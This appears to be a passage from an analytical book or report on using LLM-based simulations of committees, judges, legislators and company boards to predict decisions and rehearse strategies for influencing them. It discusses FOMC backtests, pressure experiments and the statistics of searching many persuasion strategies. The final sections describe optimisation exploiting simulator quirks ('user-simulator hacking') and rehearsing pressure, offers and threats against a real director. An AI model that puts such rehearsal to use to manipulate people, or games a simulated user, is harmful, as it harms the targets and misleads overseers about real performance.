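Many decisions that people want to influence are made by groups whose members disagree, listen to one another and then vote. Simulating a group adds sources of error, such as misjudging who persuades whom. It can also hide errors about individuals. If the program makes one member too cautious and another too bold, the mistakes may cancel out in the vote.

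Researchers have often chosen to simulate the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the main US interest rate. Its twelve voting members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, and five presidents of its regional banks. They meet eight times a year and publish each decision with the names of those who voted against it. Commentators call members hawks if they lean towards higher rates to hold down inflation, and doves if they lean towards lower rates to support jobs. Economists measure rate changes in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The committee usually moves the rate by 25 basis points, as in a cut from 4% to 3.75%.

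Seok, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *MiniFed*, built an early simulation of the FOMC meeting in five stages. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) predicts decisions from a debate between agents with different views on policy. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, reported 93.75% accuracy on the meetings of 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 of 16. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, tested a simulated committee on 25 years of decisions and then tried to influence it.

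### How the simulated Fed works

Kazinnik and Sinclair built each member's profile from public material: a biography, past policy leanings, and recent speeches and interviews. A language model labels each speech as hawkish, dovish or data-dependent, and the newest speeches get the most weight. The profile of Kevin Warsh, who took over as chair in 2026, includes his speaking style, his view that "inflation is a choice", and his argument that productivity gains from AI leave room for lower rates.

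Every simulated member runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and receives the same economic data, news and regional reports. The meeting then follows the real committee's routine:

1. The chair describes the main problem, such as high inflation alongside a weakening job market, without naming a rate.
2. Members give their reading of the economy in turn, with junior members first.
3. After the chair has summed up, members state the rate they now favour.
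4. The chair proposes a rate and can revise it if enough members signal discomfort.
5. Members vote. If a majority votes against the proposal, the program sets the rate at the median of the members' preferences, meaning the middle one.

Persuasion has a numerical side too. Before the meeting, each simulated member gives a preferred rate and a level of confidence in it. The program converts confidence into uncertainty:

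uncertainty = 25 basis points × (1 − confidence) ÷ confidence

A member who is 80% confident has an uncertainty of 6.25 basis points, and one who is 50% confident has an uncertainty of 25. The program treats a colleague's argument as a noisy measurement of the right rate and averages it with the member's own view, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose a colleague argues for 3.40%, and the argument has an uncertainty of 12.5 basis points. A member who started at 3.60% would move to 3.56% if 80% confident, but to 3.44% if 50% confident.

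How far a member's position shifts depends on a confidence score that the model generates. In a simulation of the April 2026 meeting, each of the twelve members had an average score between 80.5% and 85%, so the program treated them as almost equally open to persuasion. These scores would be little help to someone trying to find the most persuadable member.

### Accuracy over 218 meetings

Kazinnik and Sinclair ran a backtest (a test on past events with known outcomes) covering every meeting from February 2000 to June 2026. Before each meeting, they reset the simulation to the actual interest rate, the committee's actual membership and last statement, and the economic data available at the time. The table compares the results with those of simpler methods, with errors in basis points. The Taylor rule is a standard formula that sets the rate from inflation and the state of the economy.

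| Method | Average error | Within 25 points | Right direction | Average error when the Fed changed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 94.5% | 90.8% | 12.8 |
| Same opinions, combined mechanically | 7.5 | 91.7% | 93.1% | 13.6 |
| No change | 12.6 | 88.1% | 66.1% | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 29.4% | 28.4% | 35.0 |

Predicting no change at every meeting comes within 25 basis points of the Fed's decision 88.1% of the time, because the Fed seldom moves rates by more than that. The simulation's advantage is at the 74 meetings where the Fed changed rates. It got the direction right at 68 of them, and its average error was about a third of the error from predicting no change.

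The discussion added almost nothing to this accuracy. The mechanical method, which puts members' pre-meeting opinions through a voting formula 10,000 times with random variation, did about as well. Leaving out the meeting reduced the average error slightly, from 8.3 to 8.0 points. The discussion did increase agreement, since dissent rose by about 40% without the chair's opening or the round on the economy. *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (Holm-Hadulla, 2026), by an economist at the European Central Bank, summarises a version from March 2026 in which the simulated discussion had 29% less error than the mechanical method, an advantage that had gone four months later.

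The simulation was least accurate when the Fed did something unusual. This table shows some of its largest errors, with the simulated change calculated from its predicted rates.

| Meeting | Fed's change (basis points) | Simulated change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | −75 | −35 |
| October 2008 | −50 | −100 |
| August 2018 | 0 | +37.5 |
| March 2020 (emergency) | −100 | −34.5 |
| July 2022 | +75 | +37.5 |
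| September 2022 | +75 | +22.5 |
| September 2024 | −50 | −4.5 |

The simulation usually predicted the right direction but too small a step. Kazinnik and Sinclair describe the simulated rises of 2022 as 50 basis points each, but the predicted rates they list for that year's four worst misses imply rises of only about 22 to 38. They also describe the September 2024 prediction as a 25-basis-point cut, although the predicted move of 4.5 basis points amounts to no change. A planner is likely to care most about unusual decisions, such as a board removing its chief executive, and a simulation that favours ordinary outcomes will tend to miss them.

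### Did the model remember the answers?

GPT-4o's training data includes a lot about past Fed decisions. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it for the rate change at each meeting, with no economic data in the prompt, it answered correctly for 97.2% of the meetings. They give two reasons for thinking that the simulation didn't rely on this recall. First, the average error was 8.2 points at the 196 meetings before the training data ended in October 2023 and 9.1 at the 22 meetings afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. Second, nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome the model could recall, including the emergency cut of March 2020.

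The second argument is fairly convincing, at least against simple copying. The first is weaker because the later meetings were easier to predict. The Fed cut rates at six of those 22 meetings, by 175 points in total, and never raised them. Predicting no change every time would therefore have missed by an average of 8.0 points, slightly less than the simulation did. Before the cutoff, that forecast would have missed by about 13.1 points, clearly more than the simulation did. The simulation lost its advantage over the simplest possible forecast once it could no longer have read about the outcomes. Twenty-two meetings are too few to show that memory was the reason, but they are the only meetings in the backtest where memory can be ruled out.

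A newer model might simulate the members better, but its training data would also cover more of the meetings, leaving fewer outside that data to test it on. Forecasts recorded before a meeting avoid this problem. On 10 April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions for the rest of the year. They predicted a cut in April and a rise in June, but the Fed held rates both times. After correcting the program, the researchers began saving a forecast in the week before each meeting, starting with 3.583% for July. The Federal Reserve (2026) kept the rate at a midpoint of 3.625%, so this forecast was right, though predicting no change would have been right too.

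### Market prices do better

Traders bet large sums on the Fed's decisions, so their prices are a demanding benchmark for the simulation. In *Policy, News and Noise*, Karagedikli and Kuttner (2025) used futures contracts to work out what traders expected just before each meeting. From 2015 to 2019, the decisions typically surprised traders by 1.8 basis points (one standard deviation). The simulation's typical error over about the same period, on a comparable measure, was 13.0 basis points.

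The gap is similar in more recent years. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, found that futures prices on the day of the meeting have missed by an average of about 1 basis point since 2022. The outcome rated most likely on Kalshi, a US betting exchange, happened every time, including the half-point cut of September 2024. The simulation missed by an average of about 14 basis points at the meetings from January 2022 to June 2026.

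Traders have the advantage of using information up to the last day, but *Watching the FedWatch* reports that a simple tool based on futures prices predicted decisions with 88% accuracy 30 days ahead. That is close to the simulation's 90.8%, though the two figures cover different periods.

The Fed is also unusually easy to predict because it tries to be. Karagedikli and Kuttner calculate that from late 2021 to May 2025, traders' expectations the day after one meeting already accounted for 87% of the variation in the committee's decision at the next. Surprises on the day of the decision accounted for less than 1%. The simulation's input includes the committee's last statement, which often contains hints about the next decision. From 2010 to 2015, when the Fed kept its rate near zero and repeatedly signalled that it would stay there, the simulation's average error was only 3.8 points. Few boards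 or ministries announce their intentions in this way, so a simulation of one would probably be less accurate.

Market prices already provide a forecast of what the Fed will do. A simulation is more interesting for questions that market prices don't cover, such as what a particular member thinks or what would happen if someone put pressure on the chair.

### Right about the committee, wrong about a member

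A simulated committee can reach the right decision while misrepresenting its members. In the corrected simulation of the April 2026 meeting, the committee held rates, as the real one did, but the simulated members who dissented most often were Neel Kashkari, president of the Minneapolis Fed, and Christopher Waller, a governor. Both wanted a cut.

The real Kashkari also dissented, but in the opposite direction. Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026) reports that he joined Beth Hammack and Lorie Logan in objecting to wording that hinted at future cuts. Waller did not dissent in April. In July, Kashkari, Hammack and Logan voted for a rise. The simulation correctly portrayed Hammack and Logan as hawks and Stephen Miran as wanting a cut. But anyone who relied on it to lobby for lower rates would have mistaken Kashkari for an ally.

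Lisa Cook, another member simulated as a dove, voted with Hammack for a rate rise in October (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). The economic news had changed a great deal in six months, so the simulation was less clearly wrong about her, but her vote shows how quickly a profile built on someone's past leanings can go out of date.

The wording of a profile also affects the result. In an earlier draft, the simulated Warsh sided with the doves, at about 3.38%. With a fuller profile, he was in the middle of the committee, at 3.64%. That change was larger than the Fed's usual step, though the real Warsh's record was the same in both cases. Kazinnik and Sinclair describe the earlier result as an artefact of how the program represented him. They could spot the problem by comparing two versions of their program, which a planner with only one version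 could not do.

### Putting pressure on the simulated committee

Kazinnik and Sinclair then simulated the July 2026 meeting with the President demanding a rate of 2.625%, 100 basis points below the prevailing rate. In one set of runs, only the chair gave in. After the discussion, the program moved the chair's proposal some or all of the way towards the President's figure without telling the other members why. In the other set, the chair's proposal moved by the same amounts, but every member also knew about the President's public campaign. The researchers ran each case five times.

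| Pressure | Effect on the final rate (basis points) |
|---|---|
| On the chair only | between −2.5 and +2.3, none distinguishable from zero |
| Public demand for a 100-point cut | −9.7 |
| Public demand for a 100-point rise | +11.5 |
| Public demand for a cut, with the chair's proposal left alone | −2.6 |

The effects of the public demand are measured relative to private pressure on the chair, which failed because the other members voted the chair down. Once the program had moved the proposal at least a quarter of the way to the President's figure, eight to eleven of the eleven other members opposed it, and the rate defaulted to the median of their preferences.

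This result follows largely from the rules the researchers wrote. The simulated chair never argues for the President's rate, because the program changes the proposal only after the discussion ends. The members then vote on a figure far from their own views, and the program replaces a rejected proposal with the median. A real chair who gave in to the President could spend weeks winning over colleagues, and could offer a smaller cut after losing a vote. A real committee could also decide that publicly defeating its chair would do more damage than accepting a rate it disliked.

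The effect of a public demand is more interesting because nobody programmed it directly. Members moved about a tenth of the way to the President's figure, and two other wordings of the campaign produced similar effects. Kazinnik and Sinclair suggest that the demand gave members a shared reference point. But a language model might drift towards any number in its prompt, which would explain why demands for a cut and for a rise had almost the same effect. Giving members the same number from an unimportant source would help separate the two explanations.

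The last row of the table most closely resembles a public campaign against an independent chair, and in that row the rate fell by only 2.6 points. The larger effect appeared when the chair had also given in, so that the proposal failed and the members' median replaced it.

Running each case more than five times would narrow the margin of error, but that margin only covers how much GPT-4o's responses vary from run to run, not how much they might differ from those of real officials.

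In an earlier test, from the March 2026 version that Kazinnik and Sinclair presented in slides, political pressure reduced the average rate by only 4.4 points but raised dissent from almost nothing to 88%. That test weakened the chair's authority, and an earlier version of its prompt instructed members who hoped for promotion to consider their careers. The two designs differ too much for their results to contradict each other, but a planner would have to choose between them, and that choice would largely determine the simulated effect of political pressure.

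### Replacing members

The largest effect came from changing who sat on the committee. Kazinnik and Sinclair invented a scenario in which unemployment rises to 5.4% while inflation stays above 3%, so that hawks and doves would want opposite things. They simulated the last four meetings of 2026 with the actual committee, then with four of its twelve members replaced by well-known hawks from the past, and then with four replaced by well-known doves.

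| Committee | Change in the rate by December (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Four seats given to hawks | +43 |
| Actual members | −66 |
| Four seats given to doves | −124 |

The gap in rates between the hawkish and dovish committees was about 168 points. Replacing the chair changed the rate by about 2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that appointments matter far more than who leads the committee.

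The new members plausibly changed the result, since they held a third of the votes. The size of the gap is much less certain. At the first meeting, the new hawks preferred an average of 3.75% and the new doves 3.38%, a difference of 37 basis points. Kazinnik and Sinclair note that this is well within the range of disagreement that economists have found in the committee's records from the 1970s. The gap grew to 168 basis points because each simulated meeting started from the result of the one before.

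The backtest, however, reset to the real interest rate before every meeting, so errors could not build up. Holm-Hadulla pointed out that accuracy was much lower when the researchers ran the March version through 214 meetings in a row without resetting it. Four meetings in a row are a much easier test than 214, but the main backtest doesn't measure how accurate the simulation is even over four.

The comparison with the chair is also uneven. The 168 points come from changing four seats over four linked meetings, while the chair's effect is an average over separate meetings that each started from the same real conditions. Because the simulated Warsh held views near the middle of the committee, replacing Jerome Powell with him could hardly have changed much. A chair with extreme views might have produced a different result.

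The experiment still suggests that someone planning to influence an institution may achieve more by changing its members than by persuading them. People have long known this, which is why governments fight over judicial appointments and hostile bidders try to replace directors. The simulation adds a numerical estimate, but that estimate is the least supported part of the finding.

### Predicting decisions is not the same as predicting responses

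Tara Sinclair has compared the simulation to a flight simulator, according to *Faux Fed, Real Stakes*, an article from her university's Columbian College of Arts and Sciences about a trial run hours before the July 2025 meeting. The backtest doesn't check whether the simulation responds correctly when its inputs are changed, and her comparison helps show why that matters. Engineers check a flight simulator by moving the controls and comparing its response with a real aircraft's. A program that accurately predicted the routes of past flights could still be useless for training pilots, because it might not respond correctly when someone pulled the stick.

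The backtest shows how close the simulated decision comes to the real one in the circumstances that occurred. But a planner needs to know how much the decision would change under pressure, and history can't show that directly because each meeting happens only once, with the pressure or without it. A method can forecast fairly well and still be useless for planning. For example, always predicting no change is right about two thirds of the time, but by definition it predicts that pressure has no effect.

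As a check, Kazinnik and Sinclair recalculated all 218 meetings under different voting rules, including median voting, unanimity and various levels of power for the chair. The average error stayed between 8.17 and 8.67 points. They take this to mean that voting rules matter little in normal times. It also means that the historical record can't show which rule is right, even though the result of the pressure experiment depends on the rule.

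The level of dissent can't show whether the simulation is accurate either, because the researchers set the threshold for voting against the chair so that simulated dissent would match the historical rate on a typical committee.

Kazinnik and Sinclair offer some historical support for their pressure experiment. White House tapes recorded President Nixon pressing the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for lower rates before the 1972 election. Nixon also arranged for public criticism of Burns. Policy became looser, and Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that the pressure worked by changing beliefs, on a committee that already shared Burns's outlook. This fits their finding that public pressure works and private pressure on the chair doesn't. But policy could also have become looser because Nixon won Burns over in private and Burns then persuaded the others, which the simulation doesn't allow. The economist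 whose account they rely on leaves open whether Burns acted from conviction or because Nixon forced him. Kazinnik and Sinclair also cite research in which political pressure raised inflation gradually, as small shifts over many meetings would.

Events in 2026 show how difficult such evidence is to interpret. President Trump wanted lower rates and had tried to fire Cook. The Fed raised rates in September, and a month later Cook voted to raise them again (Rogers, 2026, *Fed issues hawkish pre-midterm October rate hold*). Nobody can observe what the committee would have done in the same economy without the pressure, which might have had no effect or might have made the September rise smaller or later.

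A better test would use many occasions when something changed for reasons unrelated to the economy, such as a member's death or sudden resignation. Researchers could compare the simulation's prediction of how the committee would shift with what happened. Such events are rare, and other things change at the same time, but researchers would learn more about influence from even twenty of them than from another hundred ordinary meetings.

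Holm-Hadulla raised two further objections to the March version. In the simulation, members disagree only about the level of the interest rate, while real central bankers also decide what to announce, what to promise about the future and whether to buy bonds. The median member's preference can beat any alternative in a majority vote on a single number, but when members decide several questions at once, there may be no such middle position and the outcome can depend on who sets the agenda. The three hawkish dissents in April 2026, for example, concerned the wording of the statement and not the rate.

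His other objection was that all the simulated members receive the same information, while real ones read different newspapers and talk to different people. This matters a lot for influence, which often means telling one person something before the others. Kazinnik and Sinclair's July version still gives every member the same national data and reports.

### Simulated justices

The simulated Supreme Court justices described earlier covered most of the legal issues in their questions but yielded too easily to the advocate. Zhang and colleagues did not test how the simulated justices would vote.

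The simulated justices covered the legal issues well partly because they had many attempts. For each opening statement, the researchers generated questions from all nine justices three times and counted an issue as covered if any question touched on it. A long list of questions suits an advocate with weeks to prepare, but the coverage score doesn't measure how many of the questions would never come up or show which justice would ask each one.

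When Zhang and colleagues sorted questions into types, using three different classifications, every simulator concentrated on one or two types, while the real justices spread their questions more evenly. The simulators mostly criticised an argument or asked about its consequences. They rarely produced jokes or remarks that one justice makes for the benefit of another. The researchers note that these matter less for training an advocate. They may matter more to someone studying how the justices influence each other, and the simulators did not model exchanges between justices.

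The simulated justices' yielding was also hard to notice, because their questions were more adversarial on average than the real ones. Yet when an advocate behaved outrageously, even the best simulators objected less than 40% of the time. When an advocate made political remarks that the particular justice would be expected to dislike, they objected less than 10% of the time. An advocate could finish such a rehearsal feeling well tested without having met the resistance that the real justice would offer.

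The simulators were better at spotting bad reasoning. The researchers planted ten kinds of error in the advocates' answers, and the best simulators caught more than 80% of the errors for seven of the ten kinds. They struggled with misleading numbers and unrepresentative samples. Instructing the model to pick at small logical mistakes helped, but adding a profile of the justice made no noticeable difference to how adversarial its questions were. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having any competent critic rather than a copy of a particular justice.

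### Legislators and the party line

Legislators leave an even larger record than central bankers, because many parliaments publish how each member voted on hundreds of questions. In the European Parliament study mentioned earlier, Kreutner and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of individual members and asked the models to predict how those members voted. The predictions reached an F1 score of about 0.79 out of 1. The score falls when a method misses votes of a given kind or predicts that kind when the member voted differently.

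That is a reasonable result for a method that needs no training on past votes. But members of the larger political groups usually vote together, so someone who knew each group's position in advance might well do better than the simulation by predicting that every member would follow it.

A simulation that predicts votes accurately could still be of little use for influence. Suppose a party has 100 members, of whom 92 follow its line on a bill and eight rebel. Predicting that everyone will follow the line is 92% accurate but identifies none of the rebels. A lobbyist already knows how the loyal members will vote, and wants to find the eight rebels or a few others who might join them. A useful test would score the simulation only on members who broke with their party, or on votes where the party gave no instruction. Errors are most likely in these cases, because simulated people tend to be more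 consistent in their politics than real ones.

A simulation of legislators also has to separate opinions from votes. A member may privately agree with an argument but vote the other way because of a deal on another bill, a promise to a local party or a threat from the leadership. The published record contains the vote but not the reason, so a model based on it may predict routine votes correctly without capturing what would change the member's mind.

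### Company boards and regulators

None of these studies simulated a company board, although a board is one of the most obvious targets for someone trying to take control of an organisation. Some of the method would carry over easily. A planner could write profiles of nine directors from their careers and interviews, then have the simulated directors discuss a takeover offer. The discussion might read as convincingly as the simulated Fed meetings.

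A planner simulating a company board would have far less to test the simulation against than one simulating the Fed. The Fed publishes its members' votes after each meeting and detailed records of the discussion five years later, and its members give speeches about upcoming decisions. Most company boards keep their minutes private, avoid public disagreement and seldom reveal how individual directors voted. A planner might find a few public decisions, such as the dismissal of a chief executive, but far fewer than 218. Someone inside the company, such as the board's secretary, could have years of minutes and might be able to run a proper backtest.

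Boards also seem harder to simulate, for the reasons Holm-Hadulla gave about central banks. In a takeover, directors weigh the price, managers' jobs, promises made to staff and the chance of a better offer, so there may be no middle position for them to settle on. Directors also know different things. The chief executive may know about a failed product, and another director may have heard from a rival bidder. Giving every simulated director the same public file leaves out much of what they would discuss.

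Regulators vary more. Some are commissions whose members vote in public and publish their disagreements, and researchers could test a simulation of one much as Kazinnik and Sinclair tested their simulation of the Fed. Simulating an agency with a single head again means predicting one person, who may also have to follow the advice of lawyers and staff who have no public record.

Group size also affects how much an error about one member matters. An error about Kashkari made no difference to the forecast for a committee of twelve, because the vote wasn't close. On a divided board of five, a mistake about one director could reverse the result, and both sides would be trying to persuade that director.

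## Does testing many strategies on a simulation find one that works on the real target?

Someone trying to win over the undecided director on a divided board could test a thousand approaches on a simulation of that director in an afternoon and keep the one that scored best. How much this helps with the real director depends much more on how accurately the simulation ranks the approaches than on how many the planner tries.

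### What a search can gain

Suppose each strategy has a true payoff, which is how well it would work on the real target, and the simulation gives each strategy a score. Across strategies, true payoffs have a standard deviation of σ, and their correlation with the scores is ρ. The planner tests N strategies in the simulation and uses the one with the highest score.

If scores and payoffs follow normal distributions (bell curves), a strategy that scores z standard deviations above average has a true payoff that is typically ρ × z × σ above average. For the winning strategy, this gives

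expected gain = ρ × σ × m(N),

where m(N) is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It rises slowly because each new draw has to beat the best of all the earlier ones.

The table compares a weak simulation (ρ = 0.2) with a good one (ρ = 0.8). In the last two columns, a strategy counts as working only if its true payoff is at least 2σ above average, and about 2.3% of strategies meet that threshold.

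| Strategies tried | Expected gain, ρ = 0.2 | Expected gain, ρ = 0.8 | Chance the winner works, ρ = 0.2 | Chance the winner works, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.31σ | 1.23σ | 4% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.50σ | 2.01σ | 6% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.65σ | 2.59σ | 8% | 81% |

Trying 1,000 strategies instead of 10 about doubles the gain, while replacing the weak simulation with the good one quadruples it. A planner who tried three strategies on the good simulation would gain 0.68σ, slightly more than one who tried 1,000 on the weak simulation.

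A thousand strategies would include about 23 that work on the real target, so a search that large almost certainly contains at least one. But the planner can't tell from the weak simulation which ones work, and the strategy that scores highest in it works only 8% of the time.

The gain also depends on σ. If the director has already promised their vote to someone else, every approach may fail, and then even a perfect simulation would add nothing. Competent messages on the same policy differ very little in effect, but offers and threats probably differ more, because they change what the target stands to gain or lose.

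### How good is the ranking?

ρ compares different strategies used on the same person. The average correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins compares different people's answers to the same question, so it can't be used as the value of ρ. A simulation that reacted identically whoever it was playing would have a correlation of zero across people, but it could still rank strategies perfectly if everyone found the same ones convincing. Another simulation might correctly identify the most agreeable director but be useless for choosing between arguments. The correlation of 0.85 for average effects in survey experiments doesn't fit either, because it covers groups of people and experiments on many subjects.

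Researchers have hardly measured ρ itself. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (*This human study did not involve human subjects*, 2026) discuss using simulations only to find the best intervention, because predicted effect sizes are unreliable. They warn that a simulated ranking is coarser than it looks, and that only comparison with human data can show how much coarser.

One of the closest tests used messages meant to help people quit smoking. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) used data from 301 young smokers who had each rated ten of 124 messages. They built a digital twin of each smoker from personal details and seven of the ratings, then had it predict the other three. People rated messages chosen by the best twins higher on average than randomly chosen ones. The average was less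 than half a point lower, on a five-point scale, than for messages chosen using people's actual ratings.

This is encouraging for using simulations to choose strategies, but half a point may be much of the difference between a good message and an ordinary one. The ratings also measure how helpful a message seemed, not whether anyone smoked less. And each twin had seven examples of how the person it simulated had rated similar messages, which a planner would rarely have for a rival.

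Predictions can look more accurate than they are when most real effects are small. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, re-examined 70 experiments simulated with GPT-4. They counted a prediction as a match if it was within 0.20 standard deviations of the human effect. In 72% of the matches, a prediction of no effect would also have passed. GPT-4 still showed some real skill, because it matched 16 effects that the prediction of no effect missed, while a simulation that ignored the treatments would have matched only about 1.6.

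Judging a simulation by whether it answers ordinary questions as the target does is risky, because a simulation can give realistic answers and still misestimate a strategy's effect. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small, older models simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment covering 62 countries. The simulated answers were nearly as close to the real ones as those of standard statistical methods, but the errors in the estimated effects were about twice as large. When they chose the prompt that produced the most realistic answers, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases.

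The simulated participants also acted on their beliefs too consistently. The correlation between belief in climate change and environmental action was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in the basic simulation. A rehearsal could therefore show an official being convinced and signing, when the real official would agree politely but not sign.

### The winning strategy looks better than it is

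Choosing the option with the highest score leads to disappointment even when the scores are right on average, because an option is more likely to come top if its error happened to be in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. *Optimizer's curse*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each one with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the analyst expects to gain 0.85 on average but gains nothing.

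Suppose each score in the selection model is the true payoff plus an unrelated error. The winner's true advantage is then, on average, ρ² times its apparent advantage. With ρ = 0.8, the best of 100 strategies appears to be 3.1σ better than average but is really about 2.0σ better. With ρ = 0.2, it appears 12.5σ better but is really 0.5σ better, so the planner should divide the apparent advantage by 25.

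The effect is weaker when one option is far ahead, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in their 2007 correction to some of the paper's numbers. The usual remedy is to move every estimate towards the average, moving less reliable estimates further. This changes what the planner should expect, but it can change which strategy ranks first only if some scores are more reliable than others. An argument similar to ones the target has often answered in public might then rank above a novel threat that originally scored higher.

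To make this correction properly, the planner must know roughly how large ρ is. Without that, a simulated success rate of 95% for the winning strategy is poor evidence that the attempt is worth making.

### Repeating the simulation

Planners can run each strategy many times and average the scores. This removes the random variation between runs but not an error that every run shares. If b is the typical size of the shared error, s is the typical random variation and k is the number of runs, then

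error variance = b² + s²/k.

An error that raises every strategy's score equally doesn't affect the ranking, so b covers only the shared error that varies between strategies. The table assumes that b is 3 points, s is 6 points, true payoffs have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the errors are independent of the payoffs.

| Runs per strategy | Error variance | Typical error (points) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
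| 1 | 9 + 36 = 45 | 6.7 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 9 + 3.6 = 12.6 | 3.5 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 9 + 0.4 = 9.4 | 3.1 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 9 | 3.0 | 0.55 |

The first ten runs help a great deal, but the next ninety add little. The benefit may be even smaller in practice, because Park and colleagues' best-informed simulations repeated 95% of their answers when rerun.

Adding more simulated people has the same limit. Peng and colleagues' studies averaged about 700 participants, each with a simulated twin. The twins' average answers differed from the human averages by 0.352 standard deviations, about as accurate as the average answer of ten real people.

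Using several models helps if their errors differ. But *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains AI agents on simulated users, cautions that simulators from different model families may share biases. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. An AI agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. A planner who saw several of these simulators agree could mistake a shared error for confirmation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement among simulators can't replace a check with people.

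### Finding the simulation's weak spots

The selection formula assumes that errors are spread evenly over the strategies. A simulation may instead have a few quirks that produce very high scores, and a larger search is more likely to find them.

Suppose one strategy in a thousand contains a phrase that makes the simulated director agree to anything but that the real director wouldn't notice. A strategy with this phrase always scores highest in the simulation, but its payoff with the real director is only average. If ρ = 0.8 for all the other strategies, the expected gain is 1.8σ after 100 attempts, 1.0σ after 1,000 and almost zero after 10,000. The gain falls because a longer search is more likely to include a strategy with the phrase, and a search of 10,000 almost certainly does.

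An automatic search keeps revising the strategies that score well, so it can move towards whatever the simulator rewards faster than trying strategies at random would. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this "user-simulator hacking". In that paper, an AI agent was trained on a simulated user whose replies hardly varied, and its score on that simulator rose quickly. With a different model playing the user, its performance rose and then fell.

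In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small AI assistant by rewarding conversations that other models rated highly. The copies differed only in which simulator played the user during training. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to act as a user, and another was fine-tuned on messages that real users had written to chatbots. The researchers then had 283 people work on writing tasks, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

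| Test | Before training | Trained on role-playing simulator | Trained on fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with role-playing simulator (0–100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with fine-tuned simulator (0–100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant | | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training the assistant on the role-playing simulator raised its score on that simulator by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. When the simulator was fine-tuned on people's messages, training on it made people like the assistant modestly more. Using a larger model for the simulator helped only with this fine-tuning, so a more capable model may not fix an unrealistic role-play.

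The set-up resembles a rehearsal, although the task is writing help rather than persuasion, because a search improves its results on a simulated person before being tested with real people. The simulator that worked was trained on a large collection of real conversations, and a planner would not have such a collection for one director.

Agents trained on simulated users sometimes succeed with real people. In what they call a preliminary test, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, tried their trained agents on five PhD students, who answered the agents' questions in guessing games. The agents did better with the students than with simulated users, partly because the students sometimes gave hints despite instructions not to.

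Evidence from sales suggests which strategies a search might wrongly favour. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations, 793 of which ended in a payment, between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Chen gave a model a real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that with what the customer wrote.

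After a sales pitch, 75% of the simulated customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 45% of the real ones. After a push to close the deal, 11% of simulated customers resisted, compared with 19% of real ones. Where a real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked how much it cost. Picking the strategy that works best on this simulator would tend to produce one that applies too much pressure, because the simulated customers respond to pressure more favorably than real customers do.

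Telling the model that it could be uninterested or impatient made its average behaviour realistic, but it then resisted too much when playing people who later paid. It could imitate a refusal but not predict who would refuse. Using DeepSeek instead of Claude to play the customers gave nearly the same result. The study covers one unusual market, and a language model classified the messages, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other settings.

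### The target can change

Even a perfect simulation describes the target only as it was at the time of the rehearsal, and the target may change before the real approach. Suppose the real payoffs at those two times have a correlation of r, and the simulated payoffs have a correlation of ρ with the real ones at the time of the rehearsal. If the changes are unrelated to the simulation's errors, the simulated payoffs have a correlation of ρ × r with the real ones on the day of the approach. With ρ = 0.8 and r = 0.5, that correlation is 0.4, which halves the expected gain.

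Such changes happen partly because people take advice. A simulated director replies immediately without consulting anyone, but the real one may call a lawyer or ask for a week to think. If the director calls a lawyer, the strategy has to work on the lawyer too, and the planner may not know who that is.

Targets also talk to each other. If the planner searches for the best message for each director separately, the messages will tend to differ, because each is chosen for its score on that director's simulation. One director might hear that the takeover will protect jobs and another that it will cut costs. Both messages could succeed in rehearsal and fail when the directors tell each other what they heard.

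If the target learns about the rehearsal, a convincing argument becomes weaker evidence. Suppose a single attempt produces a convincing argument 40% of the time when the claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. A convincing argument then has a strength of 4, which raises the target's belief in the claim from 20% to 50%, as in the earlier courtroom example.

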